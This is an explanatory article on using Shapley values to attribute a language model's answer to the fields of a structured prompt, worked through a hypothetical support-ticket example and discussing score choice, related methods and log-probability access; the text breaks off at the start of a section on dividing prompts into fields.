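# Shapley-value attribution over the fields of a structured prompt

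## Prompt fields, output probabilities and Shapley values

Shapley-value attribution over prompt fields divides the credit for a language model's answer among the fields, or named parts, of its prompt. Much of the text that software sends to language models has a regular structure, with fields such as a role, a rule, data on the case, and an instruction on how to answer. People who rely on the answer may want to know how much it depends on the rule and how much on the data. The obvious test is to delete one field and run the model again, which works well enough if the fields act separately, but often they don't. Two fields may carry the same information, so that deleting either one changes little, or a rule may have almost no effect until the prompt also contains the fact that triggers it.

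The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can divide what they produce together. To apply it to a prompt, an analyst adds each field to every possible subset of the other fields, measures how much the model's output changes each time, and takes a weighted average of those changes.

### Reading one number from the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a text $x$, it computes a number $z_t$, the logit, for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

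$$p(t\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To produce a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Attribution doesn't require picking tokens. If the prompt asks for a single letter, and the letter is one token, the probabilities at the first position of the reply already show which answer the model favours and how strongly. These probabilities are also repeatable because, as Mohammadi (2024) points out in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, the probability of an answer is a fixed function of the exact text, including line breaks and invisible characters. Asking the same question a hundred times draws a hundred answers from the same distribution, which changes only when the text changes.

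The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certainty, about −0.69 for a probability of one half and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. When the prompt allows two answers, say E and W, a handier quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$f(x)=\ln\frac{p(\mathrm{E}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{W}\mid x)}=z_{\mathrm{E}}-z_{\mathrm{W}}$$

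The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. The probability the model gives to tokens other than the two letters therefore drops out. For example, a model that gives one answer 0.6 and the other 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other tokens, has log-odds of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Rescaling the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so that they sum to one, doesn't change the log-odds. The rescaled probability of E is $1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the log-odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, positive values favour E and negative values favour W.

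Mohammadi divides log-odds rather than probabilities, reasoning that contributions add on the log-odds scale, while the probability scale compresses differences near zero and one. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.95 to 0.98. The calculation needs a single number for each prompt, called the output score. Choices other than log-odds are possible and lead to different attributions.

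### Fields, players and coalitions

A structured prompt consists of named parts. A field is one such part, which an analyst can include, leave out or change as a unit; the template is the text that stays the same in every version. Here is a hypothetical example, the ticket example, in which a company uses a language model to sort its support tickets:

```
You sort support tickets for a software company.
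Policy: Escalate every ticket of severity 1.
Severity: 1
Summary: Severity 1. Nobody in the office can log in.
Answer with one letter, E (escalate) or W (wait).
```

The first and last lines are the template. The three lines between them are the fields Policy (P), Severity (S) and Summary (M), and the Summary restates the severity. The whole example is hypothetical, including the model's scores.

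In game theory, a player is a unit that receives credit, and here each field is one player. A coalition is a set of players that are present together in one version of the prompt. The reference prompt has every player absent, and the complete prompt has every player present. Since each player is either present or absent, $n$ players make $2^n$ coalitions, so the ticket has eight and a prompt with ten fields has 1,024. An absence rule specifies what the prompt contains in place of an absent field, such as nothing, a placeholder or a neutral value. The figures below assume one such rule. A different rule would produce different prompts and, in general, different scores.

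Write $x_C$ for the prompt in which exactly the players of coalition $C$ are present. The gain of the coalition is its output score minus the score of the reference prompt:

$$v(C)=f(x_C)-f(x_\emptyset)$$

These are the eight prompts of the hypothetical ticket example, with the log-odds of E as the output score.

| Fields present | Log-odds of E | Probability of E | Gain over the reference prompt |
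|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none (reference prompt) | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0 |
| P | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| P, S | 1.8 | 0.86 | 3.0 |
| P, M | 0.8 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| S, M | 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| P, S, M (complete prompt) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 3.2 |

With no fields at all the model leans towards waiting. With all three it favours escalation, and the total to divide is 3.2.

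The marginal contribution of a player to a coalition is the change in output score when the player joins it, $v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)$. In the table, adding Severity to the reference prompt raises the score by 2.0. Adding it to Policy raises the score by $3.0-0.4=2.6$, since the rule about severity 1 now has a severity to apply to. Adding it to the Summary raises the score by only $2.2-1.6=0.6$, because the Summary already reveals the severity, and adding it to both raises the score by $3.2-2.0=1.2$. Simple tests measure Severity's alone effect, 2.0, and its left-out effect, 1.2. All four values are valid measures of Severity's contribution, and a division of credit has to combine them into one number.

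### Averaging over joining orders

Imagine the analyst starting from the reference prompt and adding the fields one after another until the prompt is complete. Each field gets credit for the change in score at the moment it joins. The trouble is that the credit depends on the order, and nothing about the ticket makes one order the right one. The Shapley value takes every order in turn and averages:

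$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\omega}\Big[v\big(B_i(\omega)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_i(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the $n!$ joining orders and $B_i(\omega)$ is the set of players that joined before player $i$ in order $\omega$.

Three fields can join in six orders. If Policy joins first, then Severity, then the Summary, Policy adds 0.4, Severity adds $3.0-0.4=2.6$ and the Summary adds $3.2-3.0=0.2$. In the reverse order, the Summary adds 1.6, Severity adds $2.2-1.6=0.6$ and Policy adds $3.2-2.2=1.0$. The same subtraction gives each field's contribution in the other four orders.

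| Joining order | P adds | S adds | M adds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P, S, M | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| P, M, S | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| S, P, M | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| S, M, P | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| M, P, S | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| M, S, P | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Sum of the six | 4.2 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 19.2 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

The Shapley values of the hypothetical ticket example are therefore 0.7 for Policy, 1.6 for Severity and 0.9 for the Summary, which sum to 3.2. Since the score is in log-odds, exponentiating each value gives a factor on the odds. These factors are roughly 2.0, 5.0 and 2.5, and their product is the total factor of 24.5 by which the odds of E against W rise, from about 0.30 to about 7.4.

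The joining order is used only in the calculation and does not affect where a field appears in the prompt. Policy precedes Severity in every coalition that contains both, even when the analyst adds Severity first. The six orders therefore need only eight prompts, because "P, then S" and "S, then P" produce the same text with the same score.

The same fact allows a shorter formula. Many orders share the same set of predecessors for player $i$, so one can list the coalitions instead and weight each by how often it turns up:

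$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all players and $|C|$ the number of players in $C$. The members of $C$ can join in $|C|!$ orders before player $i$, and the players left over in $(n-|C|-1)!$ orders after it. The fraction is then, as Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture notes, explains, the probability that a random order puts exactly the members of $C$ ahead of player $i$. With three players the weights are $\tfrac13$ for the empty coalition, $\tfrac16$ for each coalition of one and $\tfrac13$ for the coalition of the two others. For Severity:

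$$\phi_S=\tfrac13(2.0)+\tfrac16(2.6)+\tfrac16(0.6)+\tfrac13(1.2)=1.6$$

Policy and the Summary come out as before:

$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(0.4)+\tfrac16(1.0)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac13(1.0)=0.7$$

$$\phi_M=\tfrac13(1.6)+\tfrac16(1.6)+\tfrac16(0.2)+\tfrac13(0.2)=0.9$$

The weights look odd at first, because a coalition of one gets half the weight of the empty coalition. There are two coalitions of one, though, so each size gets a third in all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values*, write the formula in a way that brings this out: average the player's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then average over the sizes. Severity has averages of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.6. (The middle average happens to equal the final value for all three fields of the ticket. That is an accident of these figures and no shortcut.)

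Ten fields have more than 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 coalitions, and the number of model calls depends on the number of coalitions. Longer lists of fields need sampling.

### The four properties

Other averages are possible, such as the unweighted mean of the four marginal contributions or the mean of the alone effect and the left-out effect. The argument for Shapley's weights is a theorem that no other rule for dividing the total has all four of the following properties.

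Efficiency requires the Shapley values to add up to the gain of the complete prompt. In the table of joining orders, the row for P, S, M has contributions $v(P)$, $v(PS)-v(P)$ and $v(PSM)-v(PS)$, which sum to $v(PSM)=3.2$ because the other terms cancel. The same happens in every row, so the Shapley values, which average the contributions over all orders, also sum to 3.2.

The terms cancel only if $v(PS)$ has the same value both times it occurs, as it does when probabilities are read directly from the model. If the score instead depends on a randomly drawn reply, and each evaluation draws a new one, the two values generally differ. *llmSHAP* (2025), an analysis of several ways to apply Shapley values to language models, reports that efficiency fails in this case. Averaging several draws makes the values more stable but doesn't restore the exact sum if the draws are new each time. Storing one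 result per coalition and reusing it does restore the sum, but the attribution may then make the model seem less random than it is in actual use.

Symmetry requires two players to have equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. It depends only on the fields' effects on the score, not on their names or meanings. In the ticket example, Severity and the Summary mean much the same thing to a human reader, but they are not symmetric because Severity adds 2.0 to the reference prompt's score and the Summary adds 1.6.

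The null player property gives a Shapley value of zero to a player that doesn't change the score of any coalition it joins. For example, if the prompt also had a ticket number, and adding it left all eight scores unchanged, its Shapley value would be zero. The Summary contributes only 0.2 when it joins last, but it is far from a null player because it adds 1.6 when Severity is missing.

Additivity means that if every coalition's gain is the sum of its gains in two games with the same players, each player's value is the sum of its values in those games. Log-odds are the log-probability of E minus the log-probability of W, so a field's value for the log-odds is its value for the first minus its value for the second. This shows an analyst whether a field made E more likely or only made W less likely. Additivity also applies across prompts. If a thousand tickets have the same fields, a field's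 average value across the tickets is its value for the average score.

Narahari proves that only one rule meets these four requirements. The proof starts with a simple game in which a coalition gains 1 if it contains every member of a given group of players $D$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $D$ are null players and get nothing. Players inside $D$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $1/|D|$. Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such simple games, each multiplied by some positive or negative number. Additivity then fixes the values in every game.

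An example in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) illustrates the proof and the problem with changing one input at a time. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. When both are 1, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that changes one input at a time gives both zero credit, even though they alone produced the output. For the Shapley values, an absent input counts as 0. The gain is then 1 for either input alone and 1 for the two together. This game is the sum of the simple games for each input, minus the simple game for the pair (with both present, $1+1-1=1$), so each input gets $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

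Shapley and Narahari both use three axioms instead of four, but they only group the same requirements differently. Narahari's carrier axiom requires the members of any set that includes every player with an influence to divide the whole gain among themselves. Efficiency and the null player property both follow from it.

The theorem specifies how to divide a given set of gains, but not whether those were the right gains to divide. Mohammadi makes explicit that the analyst's choice of players, reference and score scale determines the division. A different list of fields or a different rule for absent fields defines a different game, whose Shapley values satisfy the four properties just as well.

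### From cooperative games to prompts

Lloyd Shapley developed the Shapley value during his doctoral work at Princeton to solve a problem in game theory, and published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumes that players can put a value on every prospect, including the prospect of playing another game, so it needed a way to determine what a game is worth to a player before play begins. Shapley started from three axioms with simple interpretations and showed that they determine this value uniquely.

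Shapley values can be applied to a statistical model by treating its inputs as the players and its prediction as what they produce. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, did this for single predictions of classifiers, using sampling to reduce the computation. Their 2014 paper extended the approach to prediction models of any type, including regression. In that paper, an input is absent when its value is unknown, and a coalition's score is the expected prediction given only the inputs that are present. The paper contains both forms of the formula above. It also reports a controlled experiment with 122 participants, whose results suggest that such explanations improved people's understanding of a model. The experiment used explanations of ordinary prediction models, so the finding may or may not carry over to readers of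 prompt attributions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name most practitioners use for the approach, SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all start from a base value and add one number for each input that is present. For the complete ticket prompt, the sum is $2.0=-1.2+0.7+1.6+0.9$, where the starting value is the score of the reference prompt. To determine the numbers for the inputs, Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different set of requirements. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness gives no credit to an input that is absent from the case being explained. Consistency requires that if an input's marginal contributions are at least as large in a second model as in the first, whichever other inputs are present, its credit must be at least as large too. Only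 the Shapley values meet all three requirements. Consistency may be the most persuasive for someone comparing two versions of a model on the same prompt, since without it a field's contribution could rise in every coalition while its credit fell. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates the wide adoption of the approach to this paper and its accompanying software library.

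Shapley values were later applied to the text given to language models, with players of different sizes. Gao's *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023), an online forum post, studies the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Gao had altered one number in these steps and let GPT-4 continue. In 68% of cases where the original answer was correct, the error did not carry through to the new answer. To see which earlier numbers a later number depended on, he treated the earlier numbers as players, used the log-probability of the later number as the output score, and replaced absent numbers with underscores. He chose Shapley values because of the two-input problem described earlier. If a model takes the most common of three values in its context, altering one of them hardly changes the output, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. Gao then set negative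 values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one, so the published figures are shares and no longer add up to a change in log-probability.

The order in which players join is separate from the order of words in the prompt, because blanking out a number or putting it back leaves every other token where it was. One commenter on the post confused the two and doubted that the method suits language models, since it lets players join in any order and order matters in text.

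In December 2023 Liu and colleagues treated whole prompts as players. Their output score was a model's accuracy on a set of test questions, and a coalition was a set of prompts used together, either by voting or as worked examples placed before the question. Coalitions and marginal contributions are defined as above, but the resulting values measure how much a prompt helps the model answer correctly. An attribution over log-probabilities instead shows what made one particular answer more or less likely, whether or not it was right.

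Mohammadi's study first appeared on March 29, 2024. Its current version tests four open-weight models, whose published parameters allow exact probabilities, on simulated consumer choices, such as choosing between two flights. The output score is the log-odds of the two answer letters. The players are either components of the prompt, mostly single words, or edits to it. When the players are edits, the reference is an ordinary, complete question, and a player is "absent" when its edit has not been made, so a player can be absent without leaving a gap in the text. The same approach works for fields. For example, an analyst could use last month's policy text as the reference and treat the switch to the new text as a player.

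Of these works, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi's *TabSHAP* (April 2026) comes closest to using fields in this report's sense. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to classify rows from two data tables, one on income and one on heart disease, after writing each row as a string of pairs such as "age:50 workclass:private" inside a fixed template. Each pair is a player, and an absent pair is removed whole. They argue that deleting single tokens can turn a value into a false one, such as an age of 50 into 0, so that the model responds to the damage.

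Despite its name, *TabSHAP* computes what Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a tractable proxy for Shapley values, not the exact values. They score a coalition by how similar the model's class probabilities for it are to those for the full row. A pair's credit is the average score of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that do not, without Shapley's weights. They then subtract the lowest credit from all of them and rescale the results to sum to one. This last step preserves the ranking of the pairs, which is their main use of the scores, but a credit of zero no longer means that a pair contributed nothing. In the hypothetical ticket example, it would turn the Shapley values 0.7, 1.6 and 0.9 into 0, 0.82 and 0.18. Policy would get no credit, although adding it raises the score in all four coalitions it can join.

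## Choosing which output probability to explain

A field can have a large effect on one output score and none on another, so the analyst has to choose a score before dividing credit among the fields. The ticket example uses the log-odds between its two answers. Other options are the probability of one answer, the logarithm of that probability, the likelihood of a whole reply, or the distance between two output distributions.

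### Scores for a one-token answer

The probability of one token is the simplest score, and it suits an analyst who wants to know how often the model will give an answer. If the software samples replies from the model's probabilities, a field with a Shapley value of 0.10 accounts for ten more escalations, on average, in every hundred runs on the same ticket. Log-probability measures proportional change, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.30, the same as a rise from 0.09 to 0.90, although few users would notice the first. Log-odds compare two answers and leave out every other token.

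These scores differ when a field affects how well the model keeps to the answer format. Suppose that without an answer instruction, each of two labels has a probability of 0.05, and the remaining 0.90 goes to openings such as "The" or "I". Adding the instruction raises both labels to 0.45. Each label's log-probability rises by $\ln(0.45/0.05)=2.20$, while the log-odds between them stay at zero. Both results are correct, because the instruction made both labels more likely without changing their probabilities relative to each other.

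Real instructions can be less neutral than this one. When Mohammadi asked Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer the flight question, the letter B in the instruction to answer A or B influenced the log-odds more than any other piece of the prompt.

Near certainty, a large change in log-odds produces only a small change in probability. A rise in log-odds from 4 to 6 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 but raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. That difference hardly matters to someone reading one answer, but over 100,000 such tickets it reduces the expected number of wrong "wait" answers from about 1,800 to about 250. Log-odds are therefore the better score for studying rare failures.

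The following table shows the Shapley values of the hypothetical ticket example recomputed for four scores, assuming that the probabilities of E and W sum to 1. Percentages are shares of the total.

| Output score | Policy | Severity | Summary | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-odds of E against W | 0.70 (22%) | 1.60 (50%) | 0.90 (28%) | 3.20 |
| Probability of E | 0.12 (18%) | 0.33 (51%) | 0.20 (31%) | 0.65 |
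| Log-probability of E | 0.22 (16%) | 0.65 (49%) | 0.47 (35%) | 1.34 |
| 1 if E is the likelier answer, otherwise 0 | 0 (0%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 1 |

Policy has a smaller share on the log-probability scale because it contributes most when Severity is already present. E is then already likely, so its log-probability, which can't exceed zero, has little room to rise. In the last row, Policy gets no share because it never changes the favoured answer. The model favours W for the reference prompt and for Policy alone, and E for the other six prompts. An analyst who recorded only the favoured answer would conclude that Policy has no effect, although its log-odds value corresponds to a doubling of the odds.

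The choice of scale doesn't always matter this much. Mohammadi's main finding about the flights held on both of the other probability scales. The same model calls supply all four scores, so comparing them requires no extra calls.

### Collecting the probability of a label

A label often corresponds to several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space can all have separate entries in the vocabulary, and a field may shift probability among them without changing the answer. In TabSHAP, Chaudhary and colleagues therefore draw up a set $T(c)$ of equivalent tokens for each class $c$. For each prompt they take the $K$ most probable next tokens (ten in their experiments), add up the probabilities of those that belong to the class, and rescale over the classes:

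$$P_{\text{raw}}(c\mid x)=\sum_{t\in \text{top-}K(x)\,\cap\,T(c)}p(t\mid x),\qquad P(c\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{raw}}(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}P_{\text{raw}}(c'\mid x)}$$

The log-odds of two labels are then the log of the ratio of their summed probabilities. The rescaling still cancels, although the log-odds are no longer a difference of two logits.

The cutoff at the top $K$ tokens can exclude a label entirely. If every token for W falls outside the top ten in some coalition, its summed probability is zero and the log-odds are infinite. If both labels drop out, the rescaled probabilities are undefined. Removing fields makes such cases more likely. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, assume access to the logits of the whole vocabulary because a heavily altered input can make the original output very improbable. With an open-weight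 model, the analyst can sum over the whole vocabulary.

Labels that span several tokens need more care. If the tokenizer splits "yes" into "ye" and "s", the probability of "ye" includes replies that begin with "ye" but continue differently. To get the probability of "yes", the analyst has to multiply it by the probability of "s" given "ye". Single-letter labels usually avoid the problem.

Rescaling also hides how much probability the labels had originally. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 give log-odds of 1.10, and so do 0.0045 and 0.0015. In the second case the model almost always starts its reply with something else, perhaps a refusal or a request for the missing information. This is most likely when many fields are absent, so some of the marginal contributions in the Shapley value may describe a choice the model would hardly ever make. Mohammadi treats the rescaled probability as the probability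 the model would give if the two letters were its only possible replies, and he checked this by running every model under that restriction. The check supports the arithmetic but doesn't show what an unrestricted model would have written.

A simple identity separates the two effects. Write $m(x)$ for the total unscaled probability of all the labels. Then

$$\ln P_{\text{raw}}(\mathrm{E}\mid x)=\ln m(x)+\ln P(\mathrm{E}\mid x)$$

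By additivity, a field's value for the log-probability of E is its value for keeping to the format plus its value for preferring E among the allowed answers. In the hypothetical instruction example, $m$ rises from 0.10 to 0.90, which accounts for all of the 2.20. An analyst who reports log-odds should at least report the smallest $m$ among the coalitions.

### Distance from the complete prompt's output

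TabSHAP's similarity score is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a coalition's rescaled class distribution $P_C$ and the complete prompt's distribution $P_N$. With $M$ as the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_N,P_C)=\tfrac12\sum_c P_N(c)\ln\frac{P_N(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c P_C(c)\ln\frac{P_C(c)}{M(c)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between a coalition's output distribution and the complete prompt's is zero when the two are identical and $\ln 2$ when they have no outcome in common. The coalition's score is $1-\mathrm{JSD}/\ln 2$, so the complete prompt always scores 1. Chaudhary and colleagues chose this measure because it covers all classes at once and reflects changes in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

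The drawback of a distance is that it doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. In the hypothetical ticket example, the complete prompt gives E a probability of 0.88. Removing Policy lowers the probability to 0.73, which gives a similarity to the complete prompt of 0.974. A prompt that gave E a probability of 0.975 would have the same similarity. Removing a field that supports E can therefore reduce similarity by as much as removing a field that opposes it, and both fields get positive credit in that comparison. For coalitions near the reference prompt, where E is unlikely, adding the opposing field moves the output further from 0.88, so the field gets negative credit. Its final value combines these positive and negative credits and can have either sign.

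TabSHAP's credits show which fields help reproduce the complete prompt's output, whatever that output is. They don't show whether a field makes a given class more or less likely, and neither do the two other distances Chaudhary and colleagues tried. With more than two classes, an analyst who needs this information can compute a separate attribution for each class, using the log-odds of that class against all the others as the score. This requires no further model calls.

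### Scores for a longer reply

Many prompts ask for a sentence or a paragraph. The analyst can generate the reply once from the complete prompt and then, for each coalition, feed the same reply back to the model and read how probable each of its tokens was. For a reply $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide this sum by $\ell$ in their method, MExGen, to normalise for length. For a single fixed reply the division has no effect on shares or rankings, because it shrinks every Shapley value by the same factor. It matters when an analyst averages over many tickets, since an undivided sum gives longer replies more weight.

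Log-likelihood measures support for the exact wording of a reply. Suppose the ticket prompt asked for a sentence, and the model replied "Escalate, because nobody in the office can log in." The Summary contains most of those words and would get a lot of credit for them, regardless of how much it contributed to the decision. Because Shapley values are additive, a field's value for the reply is the sum of its values for the individual tokens, so the analyst can look at the value for "Escalate" on its own.

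MExGen also has a set of scores for models that return only text. The model writes a new reply for each altered prompt, and the scores measure how close each new reply is to the original. One compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Another, BERTScore, matches the embeddings of individual tokens. Two more use an auxiliary language model to measure how probable the original reply is given the new one. The last uses a model trained on logical relations between sentences to estimate the log-odds that the original reply implies the new one.

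Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how these scores rank the parts of an input. In one summarisation test and one question-answering test, rankings from the text-only scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with each other, but at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from log-probabilities. They recommend log-probabilities where available, with BERTScore as the closest substitute. However, in their user study of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought that explanations based on BERTScore better reflected how the model had produced its summary, against 35% for log-probabilities. These responses show which explanations people found convincing, but not which were more accurate.

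Text-only scores discard a lot of information when answers are short. If the software always picks the most probable token, a one-letter reply has only two possible texts, so any similarity score reduces to the last row of the ticket table, where Policy's attribution is zero.

### The Attribution Contract

With a longer reply, the score alone no longer determines what an attribution means. A model that writes left to right uses the earlier words of its reply as input for the later ones, so the earlier words could also receive credit. In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) proposes that every attribution should state five things, listed here for the hypothetical ticket example.

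| Element | Ticket example |
|---|---|
| Score | log-odds of E against W |
| What is held fixed | the template |
| Output to be explained | the first token of the reply |
| Generative process | the model reads the prompt and predicts one token |
| Features eligible for credit | Policy, Severity and Summary |

Nguyen illustrates the need for such a statement with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If both the prompt and the earlier French words can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. If the French words stay in place but only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black", even though the model, the text and the attribution method are the same. A third version treats the whole French sentence as the output and again gives credit only to the prompt.

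Confusing these versions can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Nguyen describes someone investigating why a summary mentions a person who isn't in the source document. An attribution over both the document and the summary gives most of the credit for the name to the summary's preceding words. The investigator concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error, but the attribution only showed which words helped predict the next token. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. To learn what in the document led to the name, the investigator has to attribute over the document alone and keep the earlier part of the summary fixed.

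Two analysts could agree on all five elements and still get different Shapley values, because the elements omit the absence rule and the reference prompt. Nguyen would presumably count both as part of the method.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, so the analyst must decide how to handle that reasoning when a field is absent. Nguyen doesn't discuss this case, but the contract extends to it easily. One option is to generate the reasoning once from the complete prompt, keep it the same for every coalition, and read the log-odds of the final answer. The Shapley values then measure how much the answer depends on the fields with that reasoning fixed.

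These values may be close to zero even for fields that mattered a great deal. Suppose that in the hypothetical ticket example the model first wrote "The severity is 1, so the policy requires escalation." Removing Severity from the prompt would leave the severity in the reasoning, and the answer would probably remain E. A small value for Severity therefore wouldn't mean that the model could have reached E without the field. A large value would suggest that the field affects the answer in some way the written reasoning doesn't convey, but it could also come from the model responding to the mismatch between reasoning that cites a severity and a prompt that doesn't contain one.

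The other option is to let the model reason afresh for each coalition. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(\mathrm{E}\mid x_C)=\sum_r p(r\mid x_C)\,p(\mathrm{E}\mid x_C,r)$$

Shapley values computed from this probability measure a field's total effect, including its effect through the reasoning. They are usually the right choice for estimating what the model would have done without a field. The analyst cannot list every possible $r$, so they sample several and average the probabilities of E before taking log-odds. For example, three samples with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 have an average of 0.69, or log-odds of 0.82. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 2.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91 and overstates how often a user would see E.

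An analyst could also keep the original reasoning and score the log-likelihood of the reasoning and answer together. This measures which fields made that particular text likely. A few hundred tokens of reasoning will usually affect the total much more than the one token that contains the decision.

A score based on a newly generated answer for each coalition should be checked to make sure that better answers score higher. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes a model's performance on mathematics problems to the expressions in the prompt's worked examples. Its published score is the average log-probability of the generated answer, multiplied by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so under the formula as written, a correct answer with an average log-probability of −0.3 scores −0.3, while a wrong answer scores 0. An expression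 that turned a wrong answer into a right one would therefore lose credit. Xin and colleagues may have computed something different, since they describe the average log-probability factor as the model's confidence. Scoring each coalition by the log-probability of the known correct answer, as a fixed text, would avoid this problem.

Switching the reasoning off is simpler than any of this. Mohammadi did so for three of his four models and set the fourth, Muse Glimmer, to its lowest reasoning strength with a fixed opening, so that the first generated token was the answer. The resulting values describe the model without its usual reasoning, and that version may respond to fields differently from the system a company runs. Some models don't allow reasoning to be switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model page for the company's flagship, lists reasoning effort settings from low to max, with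 no option for none.

### Access to log-probabilities

For closed models, the provider decides whether to return probabilities, and posts on OpenAI's and Google's developer forums suggest that access in 2026 is unreliable. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have returned none since o1-preview. Some later models do return them with reasoning switched off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported by May 2026 that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position with reasoning off, but that the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. If OpenAI still provides log-probabilities only with reasoning off, GPT-6 Astra can't supply them, though only a test request would show whether it can.

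The answer format can also affect whether log-probabilities are returned. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* received them for plain text but got an empty list after requiring the reply to follow a JSON schema, a formal description of its structure.

Google's newer models seem no easier to use. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports that as of late August 2026 neither model had returned log-probabilities through Vertex AI or AI Studio, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Access can also end without warning. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe Vertex AI rejecting requests for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that had worked until that day. All of this comes from individual users' tests, and either company may have changed its interfaces since. Before planning a study, an analyst should send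 a test request with the exact model, reasoning setting and answer format, and then collect results for all the coalitions quickly.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens often includes both answers when each is a single letter. If one letter is missing, its probability is at most that of the least likely token on the list. This bounds the log-odds but doesn't give an exact value.

If a model returns no probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by sending each prompt many times and counting the answers. Mohammadi suggests restricting the replies to the two letters, and warns that a required JSON schema adds tokens to the prompt, so the analyst has to report it in the set-up. If $k$ of $n$ replies are E and the rest are W, the estimated log-odds are $\ln\big(k/(n-k)\big)$, with a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the true probability of E. For the complete ticket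 prompt, with $p=0.88$, a hundred replies give a standard error of about 0.3, which is large compared with Policy's Shapley value of 0.7. Reducing it to 0.1 for each of the eight prompts would take about 4,700 replies in total, compared with eight queries if the model returned exact probabilities.

Log-odds are especially hard to estimate from sampled replies when one answer is nearly certain. If the true log-odds of E over W are 6, about 78% of batches of a hundred replies would contain no W, making the estimate infinite. A common remedy is to add one half to each count. If every reply is E, the estimate is then 5.3 with a hundred replies and 7.6 with a thousand, so it depends heavily on the number of replies sampled. The probability of E doesn't have this problem, since its standard error is at most 0.05 with a hundred replies. This may be enough reason to divide the probability among the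 fields, rather than the log-odds, when sampling is the only option.

When a model reasons before answering, each sampled reply comes with its own reasoning. The counts therefore estimate the output probability averaged over reasoning, as defined above, and the Shapley values measure each field's total effect. The analyst can hold the reasoning fixed only if the interface lets them supply the reasoning text.

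## Dividing the prompt into fields

The Shapley values in the hypothetical ticket example depend on the decision to treat three lines of the prompt as three players. An analyst could instead split "Severity: 1" into a key and a value, or merge Severity with the Summary. Either change can alter the Shapley values, even for fields whose text stays the same.

### From text to players

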